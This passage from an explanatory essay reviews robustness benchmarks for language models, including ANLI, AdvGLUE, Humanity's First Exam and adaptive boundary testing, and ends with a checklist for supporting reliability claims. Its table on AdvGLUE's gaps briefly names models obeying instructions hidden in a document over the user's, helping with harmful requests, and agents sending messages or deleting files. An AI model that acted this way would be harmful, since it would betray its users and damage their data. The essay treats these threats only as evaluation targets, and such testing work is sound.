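| | Originals right | Variants right | Original and variant both right | Variants failed after solving the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 76.1% | 69.3% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 51.3% | 37.4% | 48% |

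People scored 96% on the originals and 97% on the variants. GPT-4o solved 77% of the variants whose originals it had solved and about 68% of the rest, so success on an original was a fairly weak predictor of success on its variants.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack a real understanding of the knowledge involved. However, the problem restatement is the only variant that is a pure rewording, and it caused very little difficulty. The other variants require something new, such as handling a negation or rejecting every option, so the results don't show that rewording alone makes the models fail.

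The scoring method probably explains some of the failures too. On the negative variants, models averaged 9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers scored the open models by how probable each ending was, which favors an ordinary ending even after "will not". The open models' average on all variants rose from 45% to 65% when they were given three worked examples and reasoned step by step in English.

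Some of the variants are also questionable. In the scenario refinement example, the lady decides not to lift the barbell, and the official answer is that she "swings and lands in her arms". Another option, pulling the barbell forward, makes more sense.

### What AdvGLUE leaves out

In the cases so far, nobody has been trying to make the model fail. AdvGLUE includes deliberate attacks, but only edits that fooled older models and should leave the correct label unchanged. They resemble the misspellings a spammer uses to get past a filter, except that a spammer can see which messages get through and adjust the next one, while AdvGLUE's items never change.

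| Threat | Why an AdvGLUE score says little about it |
|---|---|
| An attacker who adapts to the model | The attacks targeted BERT and RoBERTa, and nobody revises them after seeing how a new model responds |
| Instructions hidden in a document | The items ask for a label, so they cannot show whether a model obeys a stranger's instructions instead of the user's |
| Requests for harmful help | The right response is to refuse, while every AdvGLUE item has a label that the model should give |
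| Agents that act | The damage comes from what the agent does, such as sending a message or deleting a file, and AdvGLUE gives it nothing to do |

ANLI's writers did adapt to the model in front of them, but they stopped in 2019.

An attacker also chooses the inputs and can keep trying, so an average failure rate can be misleading. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

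1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An attacker who learns from each failure will usually do better than one who doesn't. A claim about reliability on hostile input therefore needs to include how many attempts the attacker gets and what the attacker can see.

### Newer designs

#### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 simple prompts that leading models still sometimes get wrong. In one, the model looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those with no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that have different names, wording or layout. Of all the prompts, 58% include an image.

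The researchers used adversarial filtering here too, keeping an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. They chose the variants in a similar way. They also required at least three of four people to solve the original. A later audit removed 115 of the 251 remaining families for faults such as ambiguity and wrong answers, which is a high rate for such simple questions but not surprising for a filtered set.

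The scoring is the main novelty. Each model answers every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one wrong answer in six, this is 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of its four prompts' values. A model that gives 23 right answers out of 24 in a family therefore has an accuracy of 96%, but its family score is only 33%.

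| | Right on one try | Family score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company, with some exceptions. The family score is appropriate for claims about automated processes that have to work every time, and it separates models that look almost equal on one try. It does not show that the best models are less reliable than people, because nobody asked people the same question 16 times. Individual people got 90.8% of the original prompts right, which is below GPT-6.2 Astra's score on one try.

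The headline scores are also a poor guide to how a text-only product will perform. Mistakes in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and the nine best models had family scores of 83% to 97% on prompts without images.

The filter may also have affected the ranking. The researchers used seven models to select variants: three Gemini models, three Claude models and only one GPT model. GPT models took four of the top six places. They may be better at these tasks, but a filter based mostly on the failures of Gemini and Claude models could have helped them.

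#### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

A filter that looks for failures can leave items that are too hard to tell models apart. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, look instead for items that a model passes about half the time. They give each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty β, and assume that

probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model passes an item at its own level 50% of the time, an item one unit easier 73% of the time and an item two units easier 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues estimated each item's difficulty by running nine open models on every item, with 40 tries each. Their items cover refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following constraints, and keeping a correct answer when a user disagrees. A new model gets the items closest to its estimated ability. If its ability is beyond the range of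 the nine models, a search program creates new items at its level.

Because the test adapts, it can give both strong and weak models useful items and place them on the same scale. Its estimates are less certain for models outside the original range. The adaptive test estimated the ability of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, to keep to a right answer at 1.78, while the full set of items gave 3.13. On an item of difficulty 1.78, the first estimate implies a 50% pass rate and the second 79%. Adding new items brought the two estimates closer, to 2.35 and 2.96.

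Neither estimate is a failure rate. A model with an ability of 2 fails about 2% of requests with a difficulty of −2 and 27% of requests with a difficulty of 1. To predict how often it will fail in use, a developer would still need the distribution of difficulty across users' requests, which is unknown.

### Do ANLI and AdvGLUE still belong in a robustness suite?

In their survey of AI governance, *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) still recommend combining ANLI's human-written items with AdvGLUE's edits, and adding tests of harmful requests and of performance on unfamiliar data. They argue that ANLI exposes models that rely on crude word-level clues. AdvGLUE covers several tasks and attack methods, so it can reveal a defense that works against only one family of attacks. They also want every report to show clean and adversarial results side by side.

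This argument has some merit, because both sets take little compute to run, have had more human checking than AdvGLUE++, and have older results for comparison. AdvGLUE also showed that the robustness gains reported for some training methods mostly did not carry over.

ANLI and AdvGLUE are less useful here than the recommendation suggests. A side-by-side comparison needs an original version of each item, which ANLI and the human-written part of AdvGLUE lack. Neither set is a representative sample of faulty text.

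If a new model does much worse on AdvGLUE than similar models, its developer has a specific problem to investigate, once someone has checked the labels. A good result is weak evidence of safety, because the model may simply no longer share the weaknesses of BERT and RoBERTa. Jiang and colleagues warn that defenses built for fixed attacks often do worse against attackers who adapt. They recommend that, before release, developers of high-risk systems identify the likely threats and have testers attack the system and adjust to its responses. Claims about hostile users must rest mainly on that testing. ANLI and AdvGLUE are reasonable additions for a text classifier, mainly to check that a new version has not become worse on familiar items.

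### Matching a claim to its evidence

1. Write the claim as a rate over named inputs, such as "the assistant sends fewer than 1% of customers' English messages to the wrong department". Decide in advance what counts as a failure, including whether a refusal does.
2. For ordinary use, draw a random sample of real messages, leave the mistakes in, have people label them and then score the model. If a sample of n messages produces no failures, the true rate is probably below 3/n, so 300 messages without a failure support a claim of less than 1%. A model that fails 0.5% of the time will usually fail at least once in 300, so plan for a larger sample.
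3. If the product has no users yet, measure the failure rate separately for each type of input and calculate the total for several plausible mixes. Messages from a similar product can suggest the mixes. If the claim holds for only some of them, say which.
4. To claim that typing errors or dictation do little harm, compare each faulty message with a clean copy. Check that both have the same right answer, and run the clean copy twice to see how many answers change by chance.
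5. To claim that a model works every time, repeat each request, include reworded versions and report the share of requests that never fail. One try per item cannot support this claim.
6. To claim that a system resists attack, state what the attackers want, what they can see and how many attempts they get. Have skilled testers attack the complete system, including its tools, and let them adapt. Report how often they succeed within those limits. If they never succeed, a more skilled or more patient attacker still might.
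7. Repeat the relevant tests when the model, the prompt, the tools or the users change. A new group of users can raise the failure rate even if the model stays exactly the same.
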